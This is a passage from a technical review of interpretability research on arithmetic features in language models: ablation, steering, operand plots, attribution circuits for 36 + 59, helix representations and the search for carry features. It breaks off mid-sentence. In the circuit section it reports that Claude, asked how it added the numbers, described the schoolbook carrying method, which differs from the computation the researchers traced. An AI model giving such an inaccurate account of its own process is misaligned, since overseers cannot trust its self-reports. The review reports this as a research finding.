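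Ablating several related features together can reveal a shared role. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), features whose directions are similarly close to a concept's direction tend to steer about equally well, which suggests that a concept's effect can be divided among them. But if ablating ten features together removes the carry, the result supports a label for the group without showing what each feature does.

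The information may also be in the part of the vector that the autoencoder does not reconstruct, which accounted for about half the variance in the Qwen study. The formulas above leave this part unchanged. This avoids unrelated damage, but a carry signal could remain even if every carry feature is ablated.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, propose two checks. The first replaces **x** with its reconstruction **x̂**. If the model can still do the task, the features contain enough information for it. The second removes what the features contain and keeps the rest:

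$$\mathbf{x}' = \bar{\mathbf{x}} + (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

where **x̄** is the average vector over the task's inputs. If the model can still do the task after this change, the unreconstructed part contains useful information too. Standard autoencoders did well on both checks when their training data came from the task itself, but poorly when it was general web text.

### Reading a feature's effect from its weights

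Some of a feature's effects are visible in the weights, without running any text. The model's last step multiplies its final vector by an output matrix, **W**ₒᵤₜ, which has one row per token. Applying the same step to the feature's direction gives a score for every token:

$$\mathbf{s}_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\,\text{norm}(\mathbf{d})$$

The function "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before this step. High scores belong to tokens that the feature directly promotes. A similar calculation on the input side compares the encoder's weights for the feature, **e**, with the starting vector of every token:

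$$\mathbf{s}_{\text{in}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf{e}$$

High scores here belong to tokens likely to make the feature fire.

Ablating a feature is one way to check its output scores. In an early example, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) described a feature whose weights promoted the token "board", and ablation corroborated this. Liu and Deng ran the check on a larger scale, choosing features whose ten highest-scoring tokens were closely related. Ablating the feature changed its top token's logit more than ablating the control did in 88–100% of comparisons, depending on the layer. The median changes were 0.8–7.1 for these features and 0.02–0.13 for the controls.

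These scores leave out the feature's effects through later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the earliest layers had a clear set of output tokens, compared with over half in the final layer. Other features influence which earlier tokens the next attention block attends to. Liu and Deng identified these features from the weights too, and confirmed by ablation that they redirected attention far more than matched controls did.

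A carry feature would be hard to recognise from its output scores. A carry changes 7 to 8 in one sum and 3 to 4 in another, so a feature that encodes only the carry would not promote any particular digit. Later layers would have to combine it with the digits. A list of unrelated output tokens is therefore weak evidence against a carry label. A feature that strongly promotes "85" probably encodes more than a carry.

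### When input and output labels disagree

A feature can need one label for what makes it fire and another for what it makes the model write. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used a language-model agent to write both for features in Gemma 2 2B, testing the output labels by steering. They then compared the two labels for the 215 features where both scored well:

| Relation between the labels | Share of features | Fires on | Promotes |
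|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Related concepts | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | the word "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The boundary between the first two groups is a matter of judgement. Liu and colleagues counted trucks and "freight" as different concepts, but construction materials and "mortar" as the same one. Even so, a feature's input label often predicts its effect poorly.

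*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that features steer well when their top output tokens match their effect on generated text, but are relatively ineffective when those tokens match the text that activates them, even if the features look relevant.

### An arithmetic set in a reinforcement-learning study

Du and colleagues provide the most direct evidence here about features and calculation. They trained one autoencoder on vectors from the original Qwen model and from versions saved during reinforcement learning. This let them follow the same features throughout training, because feature numbers in separately trained autoencoders do not correspond.

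They then looked for features involved in arithmetic. Each member of their set, called *R*, had to meet four criteria:

- It was highly active when the original model produced a correct answer that it rarely reached.
- It distinguished difficult mathematics prompts from trivial ones.
- It became more active across four mathematics benchmarks.
- It was prominent late in the model's written solutions.

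A comparison set, *F*, contained seven formatting features. The researchers ablated each set in the trained model, subtracting a feature's contribution only at tokens where it fired. They counted correct answers in any format:

| Test | Before ablating *R* | After ablating *R* |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 0.358 | 0.242 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) | 0.208 | 0.117 |

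Ablating *F* changed accuracy by at most 0.008. Without *R*, the model still wrote solutions that looked well organised, but it corrupted the numbers and intermediate calculations. The features in *R* also fired on logical-deduction problems, but ablating them there left accuracy essentially unchanged, so the model depended on them only for the arithmetic.

The size of the effect is uncertain. All these accuracies are multiples of 1/120, and the confidence intervals for the steering results also imply a sample size of 120. If the ablation tests used 120 problems each, correct answers fell from 43 to 29 on GSM8K and from 25 to 14 on MATH-500, while ablating *F* changed the result by one problem. Either drop alone would be borderline evidence, though the effect recurred with four training algorithms. The paper also reports GSM8K drops of 0.300 and 0.34–0.37 without explaining why they are larger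 than the fall from 0.358 to 0.242. Different evaluation settings might explain this, since the trained model scores 0.760 under another protocol. Ablations in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were inconclusive.

The random control could also be stricter. Ablating random sets of the same size had almost no effect, but only 32 of the autoencoder's 12,288 features fire at any token. The average feature is therefore active on about 0.3% of tokens, so ablating a few at random would usually remove very little. A fairer control would use random features that fire as often and as strongly as those in *R*.

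Even if the effect is as large as reported, it only supports describing the set of features as "needed for arithmetic". One feature could account for most of the drop, or each could contribute a little. The corrupted numbers could result from a lost carry, an error in processing the question or a lost intermediate result. To support the label "carry" for one feature, ablating that feature alone would have to make answers too small by exactly the missing carry.

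Holding the set of features at a chosen activation in the original model improved accuracy by at most 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from reinforcement learning. So the features a model needs are evidently not always enough to match the benefit of training. Du and colleagues suggest that the trained model keeps these features active as it writes, in a way that a fixed addition cannot reproduce.

### Why steering does not settle a label

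Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with the three highest-ranked candidates from one configuration of their study of supposed reasoning features. They set the strength to twice the feature's maximum activation on the reasoning texts, then tested the model on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

| Steering | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
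|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

None of the features helped, but this is weak evidence that they have nothing to do with reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Two of the steered models scored lower than that, which suggests the intervention damaged their ability to answer at all. The experiment also tried only one strength, well above normal activations. Finally, a real reasoning feature might not help if the model already activates it when needed. Adding a carry to every sum, for example, would make arithmetic worse.

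Successful steering can also mislead about what a feature represents. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) reports that steering Gemma 2 2B with one feature associated with reasoning raised GSM8K accuracy from 5.8% to 18.9%. Adding the word "Since" to the prompt raised it to 18.4%, so the feature may simply have made the model begin with a word that usually introduces an explanation. Consistent with this interpretation, the model wrote "Since" repeatedly when Xie steered too strongly at every step. Reducing the strength as the answer progressed avoided the repetition.

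The same study includes a feature whose published label concerned rules in user agreements. Steering with it made a larger Gemma model write in capitals 82% of the time, compared with 70% for a direct instruction. User agreements often contain capitals, so the label may describe the text in which the feature usually activates. Steering with one of the features labelled as JSON, a data format, never produced valid JSON.

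A general rise or fall in accuracy has many possible causes. A carry label is easier to test because it predicts which wrong answer the model will give. If changing the feature's activation changes the model's answer from 59 to 69, that is much better evidence for the label than a change to some other number, especially if the same pattern holds across many sums and control features do not produce it.

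### Swapping chain-of-thought features

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, a study presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, used swapping to examine chain-of-thought prompting, which encourages a model to write out its reasoning. They gave two Pythia models GSM8K problems in two forms, either alone or after three examples with worked solutions. At the last token of the prompt, they moved feature values from the run with examples into the run without them. If *S* is the set of swapped features, the new activations are

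$$f'_i = \begin{cases} f_i^{\,\text{with examples}} & \text{if } i \in S \\ f_i^{\,\text{without examples}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The decoder converts these activations back into a vector for the model's remaining layers. The researchers then measured the change in the log probability of the correct answer.

In the model with 2.8 billion parameters, swapping just two features in one configuration raised the log probability by over 3.2, which multiplies the probability by about 25. In the model with 70 million parameters, swapping had no reliable benefit and often reduced the probability.

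In the larger model, swapping random features often worked better than swapping the features that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread across many moderately active features. The procedure could be another cause. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are zero in both runs, so swapping a few at random should change little. But decoding the new activations also discards the part of the original vector that the autoencoder could not reconstruct, and this could affect the answer whichever features are swapped. Decoding the original activations without a swap would measure that effect.

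The study also trained separate autoencoders for the two kinds of prompt, but a swap makes sense only if one autoencoder encodes both runs. The method section refers to "the SAE encoder" without specifying which. The experiment covers only the second layer and the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The swap may therefore have transferred information about the expected form of the answer, and it gives little support for labelling any of the swapped features.

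### Comparing features with known variables

When researchers know which variables a task involves, they can build a direction for each value and use these as a standard for the autoencoder. Makelov and colleagues call the result a supervised feature dictionary. They tested the idea on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". The variables are the two names and their order. For variable *v* with value *a*, the direction is

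$$\mathbf{u}_{v=a} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid v = a] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]$$

This is the average vector over inputs with that value, minus the average over all inputs. To change the value from *a* to *b*, the researcher subtracts one direction and adds the other:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{u}_{v=a} + \mathbf{u}_{v=b}$$

The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next word as it does when given the real vector from a sentence with the new value. Researchers can try the same edit with autoencoder features, removing one and adding another. They also have to measure how much of the vector the edit replaces, because a feature that encodes the entire sentence could change the name by overwriting everything else in the vector.

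TopK autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences performed nearly as well as the supervised directions, while standard autoencoders with an L1 penalty did much worse. The best results came from choosing the features that brought the vector closest to its target, whether or not their firing patterns matched a label. The feature with the most accurate label is therefore not always the best one for changing the variable.

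Arithmetic needs two adjustments. First, a carry cannot change unless a digit changes too, so no real sum gives a vector that differs only in the carry. The researcher has to calculate the expected answer instead, such as 88 for 47 + 31 with an added carry. Second, the averages would mix the carry with the size of the digits. Across all 100 pairs of units digits, the average digit is 6.3 when there is a carry and 3.0 when there is not. Using regression to estimate directions for both digits and the carry together would separate them, because no sum of separate contributions from the two digits can reproduce the carry exactly.

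## What features do during addition

There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can run a model on all of them instead of searching a corpus for examples. An operand plot shows one feature's activations on these sums as a square grid, with a row for each first number and a column for each second number. The shade of each cell gives the feature's activation on that sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made these plots for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using prompts such as "calc: 36+59=". They recorded each activation at the equals sign, where the model has both numbers and is about to write the answer.

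### Stripes, diagonals and grids

The pattern on the plot shows which property of the two numbers a feature depends on:

| Pattern | Example of a rule that produces it | Sums that fit, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One horizontal line | The first number is 36 | 100 |
| Horizontal stripes, ten rows apart | The first number ends in 6 | 1,000 |
| One diagonal line | The sum is 95 | 96 |
| Diagonal stripes, ten cells apart | The sum ends in 5 | 1,000 |
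| A wide diagonal band | The sum is from 88 to 96 | 837 |
| A regular grid of points | The first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 | 100 |
| A solid square | The first number is in the thirties and the second in the fifties | 100 |

A horizontal line means the feature depends only on the first number, and a vertical line means it depends only on the second. A diagonal line running down and to the left means it depends only on the sum, because each step along the line adds 1 to the first number and subtracts 1 from the second, leaving the sum unchanged.

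Top-activating examples often fit several of these rules. Suppose a feature fires whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Its top 20 sums might include 36 + 59, 16 + 29 and 79 + 46, and the label "the sum ends in 5" would fit them all. The plot would show the feature firing on 200 of the 1,000 sums that end in 5, and on no others. As a detector of sums ending in 5, the feature has 100% precision but only 20% recall. Both figures are exact because they cover every case.

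However, they are exact only for this prompt format and token. The plot doesn't show what the feature does in a word problem or a table of prices.

### The circuit for 36 + 59

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used operand plots to work out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their features came from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt, with arrows for the direct effects of one feature on another. The strength of the arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is

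$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a*ₛ is the first feature's activation and *w* is the weight connecting the two on that prompt. After removing the weakest parts of the graph and grouping similar features by hand, the researchers found that several calculations run in parallel. Two of them have these stages:

| Stage | Last digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Operand features | A number ends in 9 | A number is near 59 |
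| "Add" features | Add something ending in 9 | Add something near 57 |
| Lookup features | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 |
| Sum features | The sum ends in 5 | The sum is near 92 |

The lookup features work like entries in a memorised addition table, turning a fact about the two numbers into a fact about their sum. A third pathway, of intermediate precision, runs in parallel with the other two.

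The two results in the last row, an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, together determine the answer, because 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. The last digit can correct any estimate that is off by less than five. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude instead described the column method taught in schools, including carrying the 1.

The circuit for a single prompt could be unusual, so Ameisen and colleagues also examined the weights between features, which are the same for every input. In the full transcoder, many large weights connect features that never fire together, so those weights have no effect. The researchers therefore kept only the features that fired on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. Among these, the weights mostly followed the same order, from "add" features to lookup features to sum features. Almost no feature represented the complete answer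 until the last few layers.

### Suppressing parts of the circuit

To test the circuit, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal activations and recorded the model's new answer:

| Suppressed features | Effect on the answer, normally 95 |
|---|---|
| A number ends in 6 | 98 |
| A number ends in 9 | 91 |
| Lookup feature for 6 + 9 | Probability spread over a range of about 5 |
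| The sum ends in 95 | Probability spread over a wider range |

Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the later last-digit features but left the approximate ones mostly intact. This matches the answer of 98, which has the right tens digit and the wrong units digit. Suppressing the approximate features for either number did the reverse, weakening the later approximate features more than the last-digit ones.

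Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the particular digits of the wrong answers. With the 6 suppressed, the model might have answered 98 because it added 9 to itself, and 9 + 9 ends in 8. But the same reasoning predicts 92 when the 9 is suppressed, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91. The results are good evidence that the last digit and the approximate size have separate pathways, but weak evidence about what the model does when one pathway receives a value it would never normally have. Suppression here makes feature activations negative, which never happens in ordinary use, so it is a stronger intervention than ablation.

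Lindsey and colleagues also chose this example from among their successes. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. However, the labels are more credible because the researchers settled on them before seeing the intervention results, so they could not adjust a label to fit.

### The lookup feature in ordinary text

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at where the lookup feature for 6 + 9 fires outside arithmetic prompts. The passages had little in common on the surface:

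| Passage | What comes next | Hidden sum |
|---|---|---|
| A table of astronomical measurements | The minute at which a measurement ended | It began at minute 6, and earlier ones lasted 38–39 minutes: 6 + 39 = 45 |
| A table of business costs | $35,820, after $26,880 | In thousands, 26 plus about 9 is 35 |
| A citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* | The year of publication, 1995 | The journal was founded in 1960: 1959 + 36 = 1995 |

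Someone with only these passages could reasonably label the feature "numbers in tables and references". The rule that connects them, "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", came from the operand plot. A reader who knows this rule can look for a sum in each passage, even though none of them contains a written-out addition and the citation doesn't mention 1959.

Lindsey and colleagues then replaced this lookup feature with the one for 9 + 9 while the model was completing the *Polymer* citation. The last digit of the predicted year changed as the two labels imply, from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the suppression experiment because the two features were of the same kind and the exact result followed from the labels.

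The citation also shows a weakness in automatic scoring. In a detection test, the scorer would have to know when *Polymer* was founded to recognise that the label applies, so a correct label could score worse than "numbers in references". However, the three passages do not show how precise the label is in ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues report only that there is "often" a reason to expect a number ending in 5 when the feature fires.

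### Why one step is not enough

It may seem wasteful for a model to have separate features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on, when a single feature for "the sum ends in 5" could cover them all. Ameisen and colleagues show that a feature cannot compute such a property directly from the two numbers. Suppose a feature at the equals sign receives one contribution from the first number, *a*, and another from the second, *b*. Before its threshold, its value is

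$$g(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

where *u* and *v* can be any functions and *c* is a constant. Now take any four numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*. Then

$$g(x,y) + g(z,w) = g(x,w) + g(z,y)$$

because both sides add up the same contributions, *u*(*x*), *u*(*z*), *v*(*y*) and *v*(*w*), and the same two constants. If the feature fires on *x* + *y* and on *z* + *w*, both terms on the left are above its threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above the threshold too, or the right side would be smaller than the left.

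Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. On an operand plot, the four sums are the corners of a rectangle, and a feature that fires at two opposite corners must also fire at one of the others. A feature for "the sum is 5" has to fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so it must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. No choice of *u* and *v* avoids this, so no feature can detect a sum of exactly 5 in one step.

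A lookup feature can fire only when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9. Let *u* be 1 for numbers ending in 6, *v* be 1 for numbers ending in 9, and both be 0 otherwise. With *c* = 0 and a threshold of 1.5, only additions with both endings reach the threshold. A later feature can fire whenever any of several lookup features does. To detect "the sum ends in 5", lookup features for 0 + 5, 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 would be enough, provided that each accepts the digits in either order.

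A feature needs an extra step to respond to two numbers in either order. If it reads the numbers directly, a feature that fires on both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 must also fire on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. Lindsey and colleagues describe their lookup feature as responding to both orders, so it probably depends on earlier features that have already processed the numbers. The "add" features in the circuit could be those earlier features.

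Researchers can use this constraint to check a proposed circuit. If a feature's operand plot shows a single thin diagonal, there must be other features between the operands and that feature, and a circuit graph that omits them is incomplete. A rule such as "the sum is at least 50" needs no intermediate step, because its plot fills one side of a diagonal.

The constraint does not apply to neurons in Llama models, which have gated MLPs. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth function that keeps its sign, and multiplies the results. If the two sums are *a* + *b* − 4.5 and 5.5 − *a* − *b*, the product is positive only when *a* + *b* is exactly 5. A transcoder trained on such a model still computes each feature from a single weighted sum, so it may need several features to approximate one neuron.

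Lookup features may not be the most useful way to describe the calculation, even where they are accurate. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that giving each sum its own lookup feature breaks the computation into very small pieces. It describes a proposed alternative in which each unit is active on only some inputs and applies a simple linear transformation to the model's vector. One such unit could cover many sums.

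### A bag of heuristics

Operand plots were first used to study neurons. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) drew them for neurons in four models, including Llama 3 8B. They first measured how much each neuron affected the answer, and found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Many of these neurons had simple patterns. One, for example, was most active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of numbers in that range.

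The researchers wrote a list of such rules, which they call heuristics, and a program to match neurons to them. The program took the sums that activated a neuron most, weighted by how much the neuron promoted the correct answer, and compared them with the sums that fitted each rule. If the overlap was above 60%, the neuron counted as an example of that rule. The program classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

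Ablation supported the labels. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other problems. The remaining accuracy is consistent with several heuristics contributing to each answer, so that losing one usually leaves the answer correct. The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm or a memorised list of sums.

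A 60% match allows many errors, and Nikankin and colleagues found that some neurons failed to fire on many of the problems that fitted the rule assigned to them. The researchers also chose the list of rules by looking at the plots, so the classification shows that people can describe most of these neurons, but it doesn't show that the model's calculation is divided up in the same way.

### Helices and circles

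Another line of research starts from how models represent the numbers themselves. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that a model represents a number *a* as a combination of nine quantities:

$$a \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10 \text{ and } 100$$

The linear term places numbers along a line. Each cosine and sine pair places them around a circle, like the hours on a clock, so their positions repeat every *T* numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalised helix.

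Adding two numbers then means adding their rotations around each circle. On the circle with *T* = 10, the number 36 is 0.6 of a turn from the start and 59 is 0.9. Together they make 1.5 turns, which ends at 0.5, the position for numbers ending in 5. On the circle with *T* = 100, their rotations add up to 0.95 of a turn, the position for 95.

To test this in GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, the researchers ran it on sums with the wrong first number and replaced the vector at that number with one built only from the fitted helix for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for the real vector and 6.1 for a general-purpose summary of the vector with as many dimensions as the helix. The helix therefore keeps most of the information used for addition. It is probably not the whole representation, because it did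 worse than the general-purpose summary on three other tasks, including integer division.

The account has a gap at the most important step. To rotate by both numbers, the model needs something like

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

where the angles are the two numbers' positions on a circle. This requires multiplication, and a feature that only adds up contributions from *a* and *b* cannot do it, for the same reason that it cannot detect a sum of 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark were unable to find exactly how GPT-J combines the two helices.

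The circles and the heuristics are more compatible than they may seem. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that slowly repeating waves give the approximate size of an answer while quickly repeating ones handle remainders. This resembles the division between approximate and last-digit features in Claude. Ameisen and colleagues also see their pathways as high- and low-precision versions of the same method, and some of their operand plots resemble those of Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons. But other important features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, cannot be described simply as waves.

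The two accounts predict different operand plots. A detector for sums ending in 5 should not fire on sums ending in 4 or 6. A wave with a period of ten that peaks at 5 should still be at 81% of its peak on those sums, because the cosine of a tenth of a turn is 0.81. A threshold can hide this difference. If a transcoder feature takes such a wave as input and fires only above 90% of its peak, its plot will show clean diagonals for sums ending in 5. The label "the sum ends in 5" would then describe the feature accurately, although the model represents the sum as a position on a circle.

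Features may not be this easy to interpret in every model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic structure is universal in language models' number representations, but that the resulting groups of numbers are linearly separable only with certain choices of training data, architecture, tokeniser and optimiser. A sparse feature fires when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, so it can fire on exactly the numbers ending in 6 only if a flat boundary separates them from all the others.

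### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The researchers had thought the model might instead rotate around a circle of twelve months.

The evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers identified a small set of directions that carry the result at the final token, then copied the values along those directions from "6+8=" into a question about months. The model tended to answer February. When they copied the values from the month question into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across many such prompts, the model gave one of the two expected numbers over 60% of the time.

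Twenty-eight neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of its neurons, perform most of this computation. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each group writes its result to a circle with the same period.

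The operand plots of some neurons show how the gated MLP combines the inputs. In questions about hours, one neuron's first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, which makes horizontal stripes. Its second reading is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five, which makes vertical stripes. The neuron combines the two numbers by multiplying these readings. But in plain addition, both readings of all 28 neurons depend on both numbers, so some mixing has already happened by layer 18.

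*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the same work by Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers are based, suggests why a model would use so many circles. On the largest circle, 16, 17 and 18 are close together and easy to confuse. If the answer is 17, the circle that separates odd from even numbers rules out 16 and 18. Consistent with this, when Feucht and colleagues ablated only the two neurons for odd and even, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

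The circles don't fully explain the result. The researchers could change the model's answer by moving its position on the circles only when they made the circles ten times their natural size, which suggests that other information also contributes. Goodfire therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

### Transcoder features and the same neurons

Because these 28 neurons are so important, transcoder features can be checked against them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched three layer-18 transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, using the same criterion that had identified the neurons, which is how much of a unit's output lies along the directions that carry the sum. In one transcoder, 87 of the 131,072 features qualified.

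The outputs of 63 of these features closely matched those of individual neurons. On a grid of sums of numbers from 1 to 99, their activation patterns also resembled the neurons' patterns, with an average correlation of 0.78. The other 24 features matched less closely. Only ten of them fired on the grid at all, and those ten had partly periodic patterns that did not correspond to any one neuron. Ablation gave these results:

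| Ablated | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features that closely match neurons | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | No noticeable change |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |

Removing all 24 features, the ten that fired on the grid and the 14 that did not, made no noticeable difference to the model's answers. Even subtracting four times their normal contribution had little effect. The ten that fired would have been easy to label as addition features from their plots, but even a complete record of when a feature fires is not evidence that the model depends on it.

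Shabalin and Piotrowski's results do not entirely support their view that the 24 features are artifacts of incomplete training. If those features contributed nothing, ablating all 87 should have left accuracy at about 75%, as ablating the other 63 did, but it fell to 31%. One explanation is that the 24 features supply redundant information, which matters only when the other 63 are missing. If so, the ten that fire on the grid probably account for the difference, since ablating a feature that is already at zero changes nothing. Ablating the 63 together with other features of similar strength would show whether the effect is specific to these ten.

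The comparison also raises the question of which parts of the 36 + 59 circuit come from the model and which from the transcoder. Across 13 transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features resembling single neurons make up about half of the activity in the later layers of most models. These features are also much more likely than others to reappear when the transcoder is retrained. In two small models with cross-layer transcoders, the features that relied most on their connections to later layers resembled neurons least. These findings are preliminary, but they may apply to the 36 + 59 circuit, because its features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also came from a cross-layer transcoder. Comparing those features with Claude's own neurons would help to answer the question.

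## Carry features

Adding 36 and 59 by hand requires a carry, but none of the labels in Claude's circuit for that sum refers to one. There is also little evidence for carry features in other models.

The feature whose name comes closest to a carry feature is one on Neuronpedia, automatically labelled as mentions of "carry" or "carry flag" in arithmetic or bitwise addition. (A carry flag is a bit that a processor uses to record that an addition produced a carry.) The feature fires on 0.002% of tokens. The page has no stored examples, so nobody can check the label against the text it was based on. The tokens that the feature promotes most include "resultado", Spanish for "result", but also "Drugs" and "pars", so they do little to clarify what the feature represents. Even if the label is accurate, the feature responds to mentions of the word, whereas a feature that detected carries out of the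 units would fire on 45% of all sums, whether or not the word appeared.

### What "carry" can mean

A carry label could refer to at least five things, which come apart in 358 + 247 = 605:

| Meaning | Condition | Where it occurs in 358 + 247 |
|---|---|---|
| The word | The text contains "carry" | Nowhere |
| A column generates a carry | Its two digits sum to ten or more | Units: 8 + 7 = 15 |
| A column passes a carry on | Its two digits sum to 9 and a carry comes in | Tens: 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 |
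| A column receives a carry | The column to its right produced one | Tens and hundreds |
| A carry changes an answer digit | The digit differs from what the column's own digits would give | 0 instead of 9 in the tens, 6 instead of 5 in the hundreds |

Of the 100 pairs of digits, 45 always produce a carry, 10 sum to 9 and produce one only if they receive one, and 45 never do. Researchers who study addition in small models treat these roles as separate sub-tasks. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), for instance, distinguishes a column that uses an incoming carry from one that uses it and also produces another. It also treats checking whether two digits sum to 9 as a separate sub-task.

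In a two-digit sum, the units generate a carry exactly when the tens receive one, so an operand plot for numbers up to 99 can't show which of the two a feature represents. Longer random sums barely separate them either. A feature that fires whenever the tens digits alone sum to ten or more would detect carries into the hundreds with 100% precision and 91% recall, missing only those that occur when the tens digits sum to 9 and the units carry. Comparing 358 + 247 = 605 with 352 + 247 = 599 would reveal the difference, because the tens digits are the same in both but only the first sum has a carry into the hundreds.

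### The search for carry features

No one appears to have published a sparse autoencoder or transcoder feature that was tested and confirmed as a carry feature. This is weak evidence that such features don't exist, because few studies have looked for them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99 and searched for neurons that represent the answer's last digit, its tens digit, or its remainder after division by other numbers. It found neurons for each of these but did not search for neurons that represent the carry.

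Searching existing labels for the word "carry" could easily miss a real carry feature, because an automatic label may not mention a feature's role in arithmetic. In the same study, one neuron's contribution to the answer separated sums ending in 1 from all other sums almost perfectly (AUC 0.999), but its automatic label was about the conjunction "and" in lists. A neuron that did nearly as well for sums ending in 7 had a label about years in discussions of US presidents.

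Top-activating examples can also make an unrelated feature look like a carry feature. One such example for feature 4510, a supposed reasoning feature that Ma and colleagues tested, describes adding numbers column by column and "carrying over when necessary". The other two printed examples concern limited resources and the perimeter of a rectangle. The feature also fired strongly on "I need to preheat the oven" in a cake recipe, and the language model used to review the evidence labelled it a detector of the word "to" in statements of purpose or necessity.

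### Other features that could pass for a carry

Even when every example is a sum, several simpler features could earn the label "carry". The following table compares them with the true carry out of the units, counting all 100 pairs of units digits:

| What the feature detects | Pairs on which it fires | Pairs with a carry among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carry | 45 | 45 | 100% | 100% |
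| The answer ends in 0 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 20% |
| Both digits are at least 5 | 25 | 25 | 100% | 56% |
| One digit is 6 and the other is 9 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 4% |
| The digits sum to 9 or more | 55 | 45 | 82% | 100% |

Every sum that activates the "ends in 0" feature involves a carry, except those where both ones digits are 0, as in 20 + 30. A list of 20 examples drawn uniformly at random from its firings would include about two sums without a carry, and about one list in eight would include none. For the lookup feature for 6 and 9, and the one for two digits of at least 5, every sum listed would involve a carry. The same could be true of the last feature in the table if it fired more strongly on larger totals, because its top examples would then be sums like 49 + 39.

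Recall is needed to rule out the second, third and fourth features, and precision is needed to rule out the fifth. Both figures also need a baseline, because a feature that fires on every sum has a recall of 100% and a precision of 45%.

### A carry is a threshold on a sum

Unlike a feature for sums of exactly 5, a carry feature could, at least in principle, work in one step. If *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the units digits, it has to fire when

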